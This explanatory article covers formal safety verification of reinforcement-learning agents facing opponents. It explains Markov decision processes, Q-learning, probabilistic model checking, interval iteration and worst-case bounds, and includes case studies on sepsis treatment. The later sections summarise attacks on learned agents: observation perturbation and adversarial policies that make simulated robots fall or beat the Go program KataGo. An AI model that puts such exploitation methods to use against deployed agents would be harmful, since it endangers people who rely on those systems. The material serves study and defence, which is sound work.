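# Formal safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents facing adversaries: probabilistic model checking, reward shaping and modified Q-learning

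## What does it mean to guarantee that a learning agent is safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers would like to use such agents in cars, hospitals and aircraft, where a failure can injure people. A high score in training is weak evidence that no such failure will occur, and it is even weaker when the environment contains something that moves and reacts to the agent, such as another vehicle or an opponent trying to make the agent fail.

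A formal safety guarantee is a statement about the agent's behaviour calculated from a mathematical model, for instance that the probability of a collision within 100 steps is at most 1%. Probabilistic model checking is one way to do that calculation. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces it to algorithms of the 1980s for checking randomised programs. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers and satellites, and more recently to robots and other autonomous systems.

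### An agent, a goal and an opponent

In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) built a six-by-six grid to test agents against opponents. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right one, moving one cell up, down, left or right at each step. An opponent moves over the same grid, and the two collide if they end up in the same cell. The agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step, to discourage delay. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends at the goal, at a collision or after 100 steps.

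The standard mathematical description of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, an initial state, the actions available in each state, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A state must therefore include all the information that affects the next one. On the grid, it has to record both the agent's position and the opponent's, because the chance of a collision on the next move depends on both. This gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations instead of 36. If the opponent patrols back and forth along a route, the state must also record the opponent's direction.

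The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step is multiplied by γ, one on the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the quickest route to the goal (nine steps at −1 and a tenth at +100) is worth about 32.6 points at the start. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for distant accidents, so a collision on the 51st step lowers the total by only about half a point.

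A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or random, with set probabilities for the actions in each state. An optimal policy has the largest expected discounted total reward.

### How Q-learning finds a policy

Someone who knew the transition function could compute an optimal policy directly. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without that knowledge. The agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. This number, the Q-value, is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

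Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how much one experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the table's value for moving right in some state is 10, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent moves right, loses one point, and arrives in a state whose best action has a Q-value of 40. The value calculated from this move is −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 10 to 12.5. The next time the agent tries the same move, the opponent steps into the same cell. The agent receives −100 and the episode ends, so there is no future reward to add, and the estimate drops to 1.25.

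The agent also has to try actions that currently look poor, or it would never find the mistakes in its table. Under ε-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Designers often start with a large ε and lower it during training.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's table of action values converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed. An opponent that is itself learning breaks this assumption because its behaviour changes while the agent is learning about it.

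Even where the theorem applies, it concerns reward, and an agent that earns the best possible reward can still be quite dangerous. In the earlier example, if the opponent gets in the way of the move to the right one time in ten, the Q-value of that move settles at 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × (−100) = 21.5. If a detour downwards carries no risk and is worth 20, the optimal agent still moves right and accepts a 10% chance of a collision. Raising the collision penalty from 100 to 120 lowers the value of moving right to 19.5, so the agent takes the detour. But to choose that penalty in advance, the designer would need to know the transition probabilities, and Q-learning is meant to work without them.

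Some methods leave collisions out of the reward and instead cap their expected discounted cost. This is closer to a safety requirement, but Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it does not ensure the agent never collides, because a policy can meet the cap by delaying collisions far into the future, and because a limit on an average does not constrain every run.

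### From a policy to a Markov chain

An MDP has no single collision probability until the agent's choices are fixed. In the state just described, the risk on the next step is 10% if the agent moves right and zero if it moves down. A policy fixes every choice and so turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no choices. This chain is called the policy's induced Markov chain.

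For a deterministic policy the construction is short: in every state, keep the transitions of the action that the policy picks and drop the rest. If the policy chooses at random, the chain's transition probabilities are averages over the actions, each weighted by the probability π(a | s) with which the policy takes it:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

An agent that still explores with ε = 0.1 and has four moves to choose from takes its highest-valued move with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. If the highest-valued move is the safe detour, the occasional random step to the right raises the collision risk on the next move from zero to 0.25%. The agent therefore has one Markov chain during training and another with exploration switched off, and a probability computed for one does not carry over to the other.

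A program can build the chain outwards from the initial state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained agents to the model checker Storm, does this. The tool looks up the policy's action in the current state, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The chain leaves out states the policy never reaches, so it can be far smaller than the full MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random, by keeping every action to which the policy gives a probability above zero.

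All of this assumes that the model assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves. If it does not, fixing the agent's policy does not yield a Markov chain, and the calculation gives a range from best case to worst case.

### Stating the property

The usual language for questions about such a chain is PCTL, short for probabilistic computation tree logic. It starts from labels on states, such as "collision" and "goal", and joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). A few operators then describe what happens along a run:

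- X φ: φ holds in the next state.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before that.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some point.

A bound such as F≤100 adds a deadline in steps. The operator P turns a description of runs into a statement about probability. P≤0.01 (F≤100 collision) is true in a state if the probability of a collision within 100 steps from there is at most 1%. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm also accept P=?, and then return the probability itself. Three questions about the agent on the grid look like this:

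- How likely is a collision within 100 steps? P=? (F≤100 collision)
- How likely is the agent to reach the goal at some time? P=? (F goal)
- How likely is it to reach the goal without a collision first? P=? (¬collision U goal)

The highest probability of reaching the goal can be much greater than the highest probability of reaching it without a collision. Gross used a model of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that other researchers had derived from about 17,000 intensive-care records. Here, survival corresponds to the goal and severe organ failure to the collision. The highest probability of survival that any treatment policy can achieve in the model is 0.8751, while the highest probability of surviving without ever having severe organ failure is 0.4667.

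On the grid, the probability of reaching the goal can differ from the probability of reaching it without a collision, depending on how the modeller treats collisions. If a collision ends the run, the two probabilities are equal, because no path to the goal passes through a collision. If the agent carries on after a collision, or if the states leave out the opponent, the computed probability of reaching the goal can be 1 however often the agent and opponent collide.

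### Safety and reaching the goal

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some "good thing" eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) bases the difference on whether a violation happens at an identifiable moment. A run that violates a safety property contains a step after which nothing can repair it, such as the step on which agent and opponent meet. A violation of a liveness property has no such step, because an agent that has wandered for a thousand steps might still reach the goal on the next one.

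A safety property therefore can never require anything to happen. As the software newsletter Computer Things observes, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An agent that hides in a corner the opponent never visits is safe but useless. Reaching the goal without an earlier collision combines a safety requirement with a requirement that something happen. Alpern and Schneider split "until" properties this way, and on the grid the two parts are that no collision comes before the goal and that the agent does reach the goal.

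Ranking agents by how often they reach the goal can give the opposite order to ranking them by how often they avoid collisions. For example, one agent might reach the goal in 90% of runs and collide in the other 10%, while another reaches it in 80%, collides in 1% and runs out of time in the remaining 19%. The probability of reaching the goal is therefore a poor guide to collision risk unless one also knows how the other runs ended.

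Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, "reach the goal within 100 steps" is a safety property because it has an identifiable moment of failure. But an agent that misses the deadline may never have been in danger. This matters for reading the 2021 grid study, where Nouwou Mindom and colleagues call the agent's behaviour safe if there is no collision, yet all three properties they gave to the model checker concern reaching the goal.

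### Verification and testing

One way to estimate how often an agent collides is to run it and count the collisions. If it completes 1,000 independent episodes without one, the true probability could still be as high as 0.3% per episode at the 95% confidence level, which is high for a vehicle that makes the same trip every day. A model checker uses the transition probabilities to account for every run the chain allows, including those so rare that they would probably not occur in 1,000 episodes.

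Statistical model checking, an intermediate method, simulates the model many times and returns an estimate with a statistical guarantee of its accuracy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that it works particularly well for Markov chains and for properties with a time limit. It cannot give an exact probability, which Gross, for example, wanted for the sepsis policies instead of estimates from patient data.

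This kind of verification is exact, but it is "only as good as the model of the system", according to the lecture slides in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness*. If the modeller assumes that the opponent blocks the agent's way in 1% of encounters, but the true figure is 3%, then the computed probability of a collision over 20 independent encounters is 18%, while the real one is 46%. The calculation contains no error, and nothing in the model checker's output would reveal the wrong assumption. Tests in a simulator have the same weakness, because a simulator is also a model. Only tests in the real environment avoid it, and those are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

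Gross acknowledges this about the sepsis model. Its 716 clinical states group similar patients together, which loses detail. Its transition probabilities come from hospital records from 2001 to 2012, and treatment may have changed since then. The survival probability of 0.8751 is therefore exact for the model but is not a forecast for current intensive-care patients.

How strong a guarantee can be therefore depends on what the designer knows about the environment. Goodall and colleagues grade the possible guarantees for shields, components that block an agent's unsafe actions. With exact knowledge of the dynamics relevant to safety, a designer can rule out violations or quantify their probability. A deliberately pessimistic model supports worst-case guarantees, including against adversaries. If the model is learned from data, the guarantee holds only with high confidence or depends on calibration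 against experience.

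## How does a model checker obtain lower and upper bounds on the probability of safe behaviour?

A model checker finds the probability that a model satisfies a property by solving a set of equations, one for each state. In a simple example with four states, the agent is some distance from the opponent in s0 and close to it in s1. The other two states are the goal and a collision, and both end the run. From s0 the agent moves to s1 with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2. From s1 it reaches the goal with probability 0.7, collides with probability 0.1 and returns to s0 with probability 0.2.

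Let x0 and x1 be the probability of ever colliding, starting from s0 and from s1. Each is an average over the states that can come next, weighted by how likely they are, where a collision counts as 1 and the goal as 0:

x0 = 0.2 · x0 + 0.8 · x1

x1 = 0.1 + 0.2 · x0

The first equation simplifies to x0 = x1, because the only way out of s0 leads to s1. Putting this into the second gives 0.8 · x0 = 0.1, so the agent collides with probability 0.125 from either state. The probability of moving between s0 and s1 forever is zero, so the agent reaches the goal safely with the remaining probability of 0.875.

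The same subtraction works in general. Haddad and Monmege (2016) point out in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that the lowest probability of staying safe is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching a bad state. An upper bound on the probability of a collision therefore gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, so only the collision probability needs to be calculated.

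Before doing any arithmetic, model checkers search the model for states from which no path leads to a collision, and set the collision probability of those states to 0. The goal is one such state. A run that reaches it stays there, so its equation would otherwise be x = x, which every number satisfies.

A realistic model can have millions of equations, too many to solve by hand. Haddad and Monmege write that exact methods such as linear programming do not seem to scale to large systems. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), most tools instead use value iteration, which approaches the solution step by step.

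### Closing in from below and from above

Value iteration starts from a guess and applies the equations repeatedly. If the guess is 0 for both states, the right-hand sides give 0 for s0 and 0.1 for s1. Putting those values back in gives 0.08 and 0.1, and so on. The same procedure also works with a starting guess of 1.

| Round | s0 from below | s1 from below | s0 from above | s1 from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
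| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.328 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.1192 | 0.216 | 0.1656 |
| 5 | 0.1178 | 0.1224 | 0.1757 | 0.1432 |

After k rounds, the lower bound on the collision probability is the probability of colliding within k steps. The upper bound adds the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps, as if every undecided run would end in a collision. After four steps from s0, the agent has collided with probability 0.112 and is still in s0 or s1 with probability 0.104. The true collision probability from s0 therefore lies between 0.112 and 0.216. After 22 rounds, the two bounds for s0 differ by less than a millionth.

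For a long time, model checkers computed only the values from below and stopped when two successive rounds gave nearly the same numbers. With a tolerance of 0.02, the computation in the example stops after round 3, because neither value has changed by more than 0.016. The reported probability is then 0.096, which is wrong by 0.029.

The error can be much larger in a model where the state rarely changes. Suppose the agent leaves s0 with a probability of only one in a million per step. It leaves eventually, so the probability of a collision is still 0.125. But value iteration gives 0 for s0 in the first round and 0.0000001 in the second, while the value for s1 stays at 0.1. With the common tolerance of one in a million, the calculation stops there, and the model checker reports a risk of one in ten million.

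Widely used tools have made errors of this kind. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small model whose correct answer was 0.75. Both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of a millionth, and a tolerance a hundred times smaller gave only 0.7497. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tested a model with 41 states and a correct answer of 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) write in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that the tolerance has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

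A model checker that approximates a probability from below never overestimates it, so stopping early understates the risk of a collision. If the property is about reaching the goal, stopping early understates the agent's success, which is a safer error.

### Interval iteration and its successors

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, computes both columns of the table and stops only when they are close enough together. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that two groups arrived at this idea independently. In the slow version of the example, the interval after two rounds runs from 0.0000001 to 0.9999993, which shows that the calculation has barely begun. The drawback is that the method can take many rounds. This version would need about 17 million to bring the two values within a millionth of each other, and Quatmann and Katoen's small model needed roughly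 300,000.

Iterating from above can also get stuck. Suppose the agent may wait in s0 for as long as it likes, and the question is how high its collision probability can be over all its choices. The equation for s0 becomes

x0 = max(x0, 0.2 · x0 + 0.8 · x1)

The correct probability, 0.125, solves this equation, but so does 1, and an iteration that starts at 1 stays there. Haddad and Monmege therefore first look for end components, which are groups of states in which the agent could stay forever. For the highest probability, they merge each group into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. For the lowest probability, they set the probability of collision to 0 in each group, because an agent that stays inside one never collides. The equations then have only one solution, and both iterations converge to it.

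They also proved a limit on how many rounds this can take, but it is very pessimistic. If η is the smallest transition probability in the model, and the run can end within I steps from every state whatever choices the agent makes, then the gap after n · I rounds is at most (1 − η^I)^n. In the original example η is 0.1 and I is 2, so the formula guarantees a gap of at most a millionth after 2,750 rounds, while the actual number needed is 22.

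Later methods aim to give the same guarantee with less computation. Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration splits the collision probability into collisions within k steps and collisions after that. For each undecided starting state, it computes the share of runs decided within k steps that ended in a collision. It uses the smallest and largest of these shares to bound the probability of later collisions. After two steps from s0, the agent has collided with probability 0.08 and the run is decided with probability 0.64, a share of 0.125. From s1 the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, which give the same share. The run from s0 is still undecided with probability 0.36, so both bounds equal 0.08 + 0.36 × 0.125 = 0.125.

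This answer is exact after two rounds, whereas two rounds of interval iteration only narrow the probability to between 0.08 and 0.44. The example is unusually favourable because every run ends from s1, where the odds are always the same. The average speed-up on Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks was about 20%.

Optimistic value iteration, the method of Hartmanns and Kaminski, runs ordinary value iteration from below, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and then tests the guess. Suppose the guess is 0.15 for both states. One more round gives 0.15 for s0 and 0.13 for s1. Neither value has risen, so further rounds cannot raise them, and 0.15 must be an upper bound. A guess of 0.12 fails the test because the value for s1 rises to 0.124. The algorithm then does more rounds from below and guesses again. In *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*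 (2025), the algorithm guesses a value for a state and tests whether the true value lies above or below it, which at least halves the remaining interval each time.

These methods have changed what tools do by default. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) says that Storm's default value iteration guarantees a bound on its error. Users can still choose how large an error to accept. In the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) computed the best chance of winning a children's board game as 0.6314 with the default precision of a millionth. When they loosened the precision to 0.1, they got 0.5815.

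Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and mistakes in the software can still cause errors. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, mention that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contained an omission that caused trouble in only one of 78 benchmark models. Their own program rounds lower values down and upper values up. Using software that checks every step of a proof, they proved that these values enclose the true probability after any number of iterations.

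On 49 benchmark problems with between a million and a hundred million states, the program was about as fast as unverified programs. The proof that the two values converge holds only for exact arithmetic, although in these tests the values always came within a millionth of each other. The proof also does not cover other parts of the model checker, including the code for reading in the model and merging end components.

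An interval is often enough to answer a yes-or-no question early. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) counts a state as meeting a limit only if the whole interval meets it. Suppose the limit on collisions in the example is 0.2. After four rounds the interval is 0.112 to 0.216, which contains 0.2, so the checker cannot yet decide. After five rounds the upper bound is 0.1757, so the limit is met.

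### When the opponent has a choice

Suppose the opponent in s1 can now either patrol, with the same probabilities as before, or chase the agent. If it chases, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.5, collides with probability 0.3 and returns to s0 with probability 0.2. Because the model doesn't specify which the opponent chooses, the collision probability becomes a range instead of a single value.

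The highest collision probability follows from taking the larger option in s1:

x1 = max(0.1 + 0.2 · x0, 0.3 + 0.2 · x0)

Chasing always gives the larger value, and x0 = x1 as before, so the answer is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Taking the smaller value gives 0.125 again. In model checking, these two numbers are called Pmax and Pmin. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) define them in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* as the largest and smallest probability of reaching a bad state over all policies, including policies that act at random or depend on the whole history.

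Pmax bounds the probability of a collision for every opponent whose only options in s1 are patrolling and chasing. The opponent might patrol at first and chase later, toss a coin each time, or learn from the agent's moves during the run, and the probability still cannot exceed 0.375. The model checker does not have to check each of these opponents, because for questions without a deadline there is always a worst-case opponent that makes the same choice every time it is in a given state. With a deadline, the worst choice can also depend on how many steps are left.

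Averaging the opponent's two behaviours does not bound the collision probability when the modeller does not know what the opponent will do. With the average, the agent in s1 reaches the goal with probability 0.6, collides with probability 0.2 and returns to s0 with probability 0.2, so the overall collision probability is 0.25. This is correct for an opponent that tosses a fair coin on every visit to s1, but an opponent that always chases causes a collision with probability 0.375, and one that chases nine times out of ten does so with probability 0.35.

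Whether Pmin or Pmax matters depends on who makes the choice. Suppose again that the limit on the probability of a collision is 0.2. If the agent chose what happens in s1, the relevant bound would be Pmin, and a safe policy would exist because 0.125 is below the limit. But the opponent chooses, so the relevant bound is Pmax, which is 0.375 and exceeds the limit. If both have choices to make, an MDP does not distinguish the agent's choices from the opponent's. Pmax is then the probability of a collision when both try to cause one, and Pmin is the probability when both try to avoid one. Modelling opposed aims requires a stochastic game, in which each player has its own choices.

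The best values for two different properties may also belong to different policies. In the board game from the Storm tutorial, players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Volk and colleagues took the policy with the best chance of winning, built its induced Markov chain, and calculated the probability that it picks all the cherries before the raven arrives. This was 0.7726, compared with 0.9121 for a policy optimised only for picking the cherries. Similarly, a single policy may not give an agent both its highest possible probability of reaching the goal and its lowest possible probability of a collision.

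### Four meanings of "bound"

Researchers use the word "bound" for several different things, and the example contains four of them.

The probability of a collision within four steps, 0.112, is a lower bound on the probability of ever colliding, 0.125, because a longer run gives the agent more time to collide. If the question includes a deadline, there is no need to decide when to stop value iteration, because the probability of a collision within 100 steps takes exactly 100 rounds to compute. But someone who reads that probability as the agent's long-run risk will underestimate the risk.

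The interval from 0.112 to 0.216 is a numerical bound on a single probability that the model checker has not finished calculating. More rounds of calculation narrow the interval.

The range from Pmin to Pmax, 0.125 to 0.375, reflects what the opponent is free to do, so more computation does not narrow it. Each end also has its own numerical interval. After four rounds, Pmin lies between 0.112 and 0.216 and Pmax between 0.336 and 0.44, so at that point we can safely claim only that the collision probability is at most 0.44.

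Sampling gives a confidence interval for the probability of a collision. If 1,000 simulated runs against the patrolling opponent contain 125 collisions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.105 to 0.146. More runs narrow the interval, but about one in twenty intervals calculated this way still miss the true value. The estimate also applies only to the simulated opponent, so even ten million runs against a patrolling opponent would not reveal that a chasing opponent is three times as dangerous.

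Nouwou Mindom and colleagues reported lower and upper bounds for their grid agents in 2021, and what those bounds mean depends on which of these four they are.

None of the four allows for wrong transition probabilities. Volk and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on their board game by letting the probability of each face of the die range from 5/36 to 7/36, instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best chance of winning, 0.6314 with a fair die, could then be anything from 0.4315 to 0.7961. They note that this small change to the die affects the result much more than the players' strategy does. Models that engineers learn from data have this uncertainty in every transition.

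### The range for sepsis treatment

Gross's study of sepsis treatment used the same medical model to calculate both the range of survival probabilities over all policies and the survival probability under one trained policy. The range runs from 0.633 to 0.8751, so even a policy designed to kill as many patients as possible would leave 63% of them alive in the model. This high lower bound probably reflects the model more than medicine, since the model's transition probabilities come from treatments that doctors gave to real patients.

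The same method gives limits on what treatment can prevent. No policy in the model brings the probability of severe organ failure below 0.4428. The probability of a state with both severe organ failure and high lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, ranges from 0.2047 to 0.4145, so the choice of treatment can reduce this risk by about half at most.

Gross then trained a neural network to choose treatments and used COOL-MC to build the network's induced Markov chain. The model stores patients' conditions only as numbered states, so COOL-MC looks up 47 clinical features for each state, such as age and blood pressure, and passes them to the network. The network picks one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. While building the chain, COOL-MC labels each state with any conditions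 the user has asked about and skips states that are irrelevant to the property.

The trained policy's survival probability was 0.8751, the highest possible in the model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the network was trained using the optimal policy, which Storm had computed from the full model. The network first learned to imitate that policy, and in the next stage a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

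The induced chain had 35,045 transitions, 69% fewer than the full model's 112,821, but all 717 states were still reachable. Gross argues that the approach will be most useful where the full model is too large to analyse. The sepsis model is small enough to check both ways, and the two results agree, but this does not test the method on models of that size.

Gross also used the chain to examine how the policy gets its results. About 22% of patients survive without the policy ever treating them. The policy gives 54% of patients the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point, and gives 10% the maximum dose of both.

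The most worrying finding is that the policy appears to rely most on the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. Gross removed one input feature at a time from the network, rebuilt the chain and recomputed the survival probability. Removing this feature caused by far the largest drop. A second test, which shuffled each feature's values among patients and recorded how the chosen treatments changed, ranked it first in 93.4% of states. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose with little regard to the patient's condition. This works in the model because past doses and the patient's condition are correlated in the data. The same policy could get quite different results in a hospital where they are not correlated, and the survival probability of 0.8751 does not account for that risk.

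Gross lists several limitations besides the age and coarseness of the data. COOL-MC handles only policies that decide from the current state, so a treatment rule that depends on the patient's history requires a larger model whose states include that history. It also needs a fixed list of actions, whereas real doses vary continuously, and it still fails on large enough models. The sepsis model's developers intended it for comparing learning algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice.

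## How do moving adversaries expose flaws in a learned policy?

In the four-state example, an opponent that chased the agent was three times as likely to cause a collision as one that patrolled. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues measured the same kind of difference in training runs on their six-by-six grid. The agent starts in cell (0,0) and must reach (5,5), under the rewards and time limit described earlier. It trains by ε-greedy Q-learning for 2,000 episodes, and the results are averaged over 50 separate runs.

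### Three opponents on a grid

Two opponents patrol near the goal and do not learn. The first moves back and forth over (5,4), (4,4) and (4,5). The second has a longer route that continues through (3,5) and (3,4). The third is itself a Q-learner and receives 100 points for each collision and nothing otherwise. It starts in (0,0), the same cell as the agent, so presumably a collision counts only after the first move.

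The table gives the collision rate, meaning the share of the last 100 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Opponent | Agent sees nothing around it | Agent sees neighbouring cells |
|---|---|---|
| Five-cell patrol | 20% | 0% |
| Three-cell patrol | 40% | 7% |
| Learning adversary without sight | 86% | 41% |
| Learning adversary with sight | – | 39% |

The difference between the two patrols probably comes from the layout. The goal is in a corner, so the agent can enter it only from (5,4) or (4,5). The adversary is on (5,4) one step in four in the short patrol and one step in eight in the long one.

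The agent did much better when it could see the neighbouring cells, but part of the improvement may come from another change to the algorithm. In this version, if the agent's chosen move leads into the opponent's cell, the agent records a penalty of 100 for that move and chooses again. This rule does not prevent every collision, because it uses only the opponent's current position. The opponent can still move into the agent's cell, or both can enter the same empty cell.

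Giving the learning adversary sight did not make it more harmful. The difference between 41% and 39% is much smaller than the variation between runs, where the standard deviations were 15 and 35 percentage points. Over all of training, the adversary with sight earned 45,625 points (about 456 collisions), while the one without sight earned 76,557 (about 766). Nouwou Mindom and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to see its surroundings and avoid the adversary. Another possible reason is that an adversary with sight has more states to learn about in the same 2,000 episodes.

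The agent did worse against the learning adversary than the collision rate suggests. It lost about 209,000 points in 2,000 episodes, or about 104 per episode. The agent loses 100 points when an episode runs out of time, about the same as for a quick collision, so most of the episodes without a collision must have ended at the time limit rather than at the goal. Against either patrol, by contrast, the agent was scoring 91 points by the end of training, exactly the score for the shortest route with no collision.

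### Why a learned policy is easy to exploit

The agent and its opponent start in the same corner, and only two moves lead out of it, right and down. Suppose the agent has stopped exploring and always goes right. The opponent can then hit it without seeing it by going right as well, and a Q-learner that gets 100 points for doing so will soon learn to do this. A greedy agent is completely predictable because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If it tossed a coin between the two moves instead, no opponent could hit it on the first step more than half the time.

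If both sides keep learning, neither settles on one move. After enough collisions, the agent's Q-value for going right falls below its value for going down, and it switches. The adversary then no longer gains by going right, so it eventually switches too. Each switch makes the other side's Q-values out of date. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof does not cover this case. In the corner, no pair of fixed moves is stable, since one of the learners can always do better by switching.

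An agent on the grid that cannot see the patrol treats it as a random hazard in certain cells. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a similar effect in agents that learn independently, which treat one another as part of the environment. Suppose that a quarter of the agent's moves into (5,4) end in a collision, and that γ = 0.9. A successful move is worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 and a collision is worth −100, so the Q-value settles at 0.75 × 89 − 0.25 × 100 = 41.75. This is still a good score, so the agent keeps making the move, even though it could avoid the 25% risk by waiting for the patrol to pass. It cannot learn when to wait because its table has only one entry for the move, whether the patrol is there or not.

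### Moving adversaries and tampering

Much of the research on attacking reinforcement-learning agents studies attackers who interfere with the agent's inputs or training, rather than adversaries that move around in its environment. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the state space, the reward, the actions or the model. Most target the state space, a category that includes changing the agent's observations. Fewer target rewards or actions.

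*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical attack. The attacker adds a small disturbance to the observations of some agents in a team and repeatedly adjusts it, within a fixed size limit, so that the agents choose actions with a higher predicted reward. This can cause unsafe behaviour even though the attack does not aim to cause accidents.

A moving adversary influences the agent only by acting in the same world. It does not tamper with the agent's sensors, actions or rewards, so everything the agent observes is true. Researchers call its strategy an adversarial policy. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of attack using air traffic control. To falsify radar readings, an attacker may have to reach the sensor or break into the communication system, whereas controlling a commercial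 drone that interferes with the radar from outside could be much easier.

A verification model can represent a moving adversary as another source of choices, but an attack on observations requires a model that separates what the agent sees from the actual state of the environment.

### Robots that fall over and Go programs that lose

Much stronger agents have the same weakness as an agent that uses a table of Q-values on a small grid. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play, competing against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversary in the same role won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

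To train the adversary, Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy. The opponent's task then becomes an ordinary MDP, in which the runner's behaviour is part of the transition function:

T(s, a_adversary) = T(s, a_adversary, a_runner), with a_runner drawn from the runner's fixed policy

This resembles constructing an induced Markov chain, except that the opponent's choices are not fixed. In a small model, a model checker could compute the highest probability of failure in this MDP, Pmax. The robots' world is too complicated for that, so Gleave and colleagues trained the opponent by reinforcement learning. This gives a lower bound on Pmax, because a better adversary may exist. Training the opponent took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the robots.

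They then tested why the attack works by hiding the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, but it lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, up from 47% when it could see. The adversary therefore exploits the runner's view of its opponent, whereas on the grid, seeing the adversary protects the agent.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The attack had limits. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three agents it faced fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of their games, but the adversary beat the other two less often than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse when the wrestlers were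 four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for the adversary to manipulate.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner up. When the extra training used only the first adversary, the runner also lost its ability to play against normal opponents.

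These robots were not especially good at their games, but superhuman Go programs can also be exploited, so a lack of skill can't explain every such weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. It won 97% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. The adversary itself is a poor player. Its co-developer Adam Gleave told Scientific American of such adversaries, "We've beaten them ourselves fairly easily."

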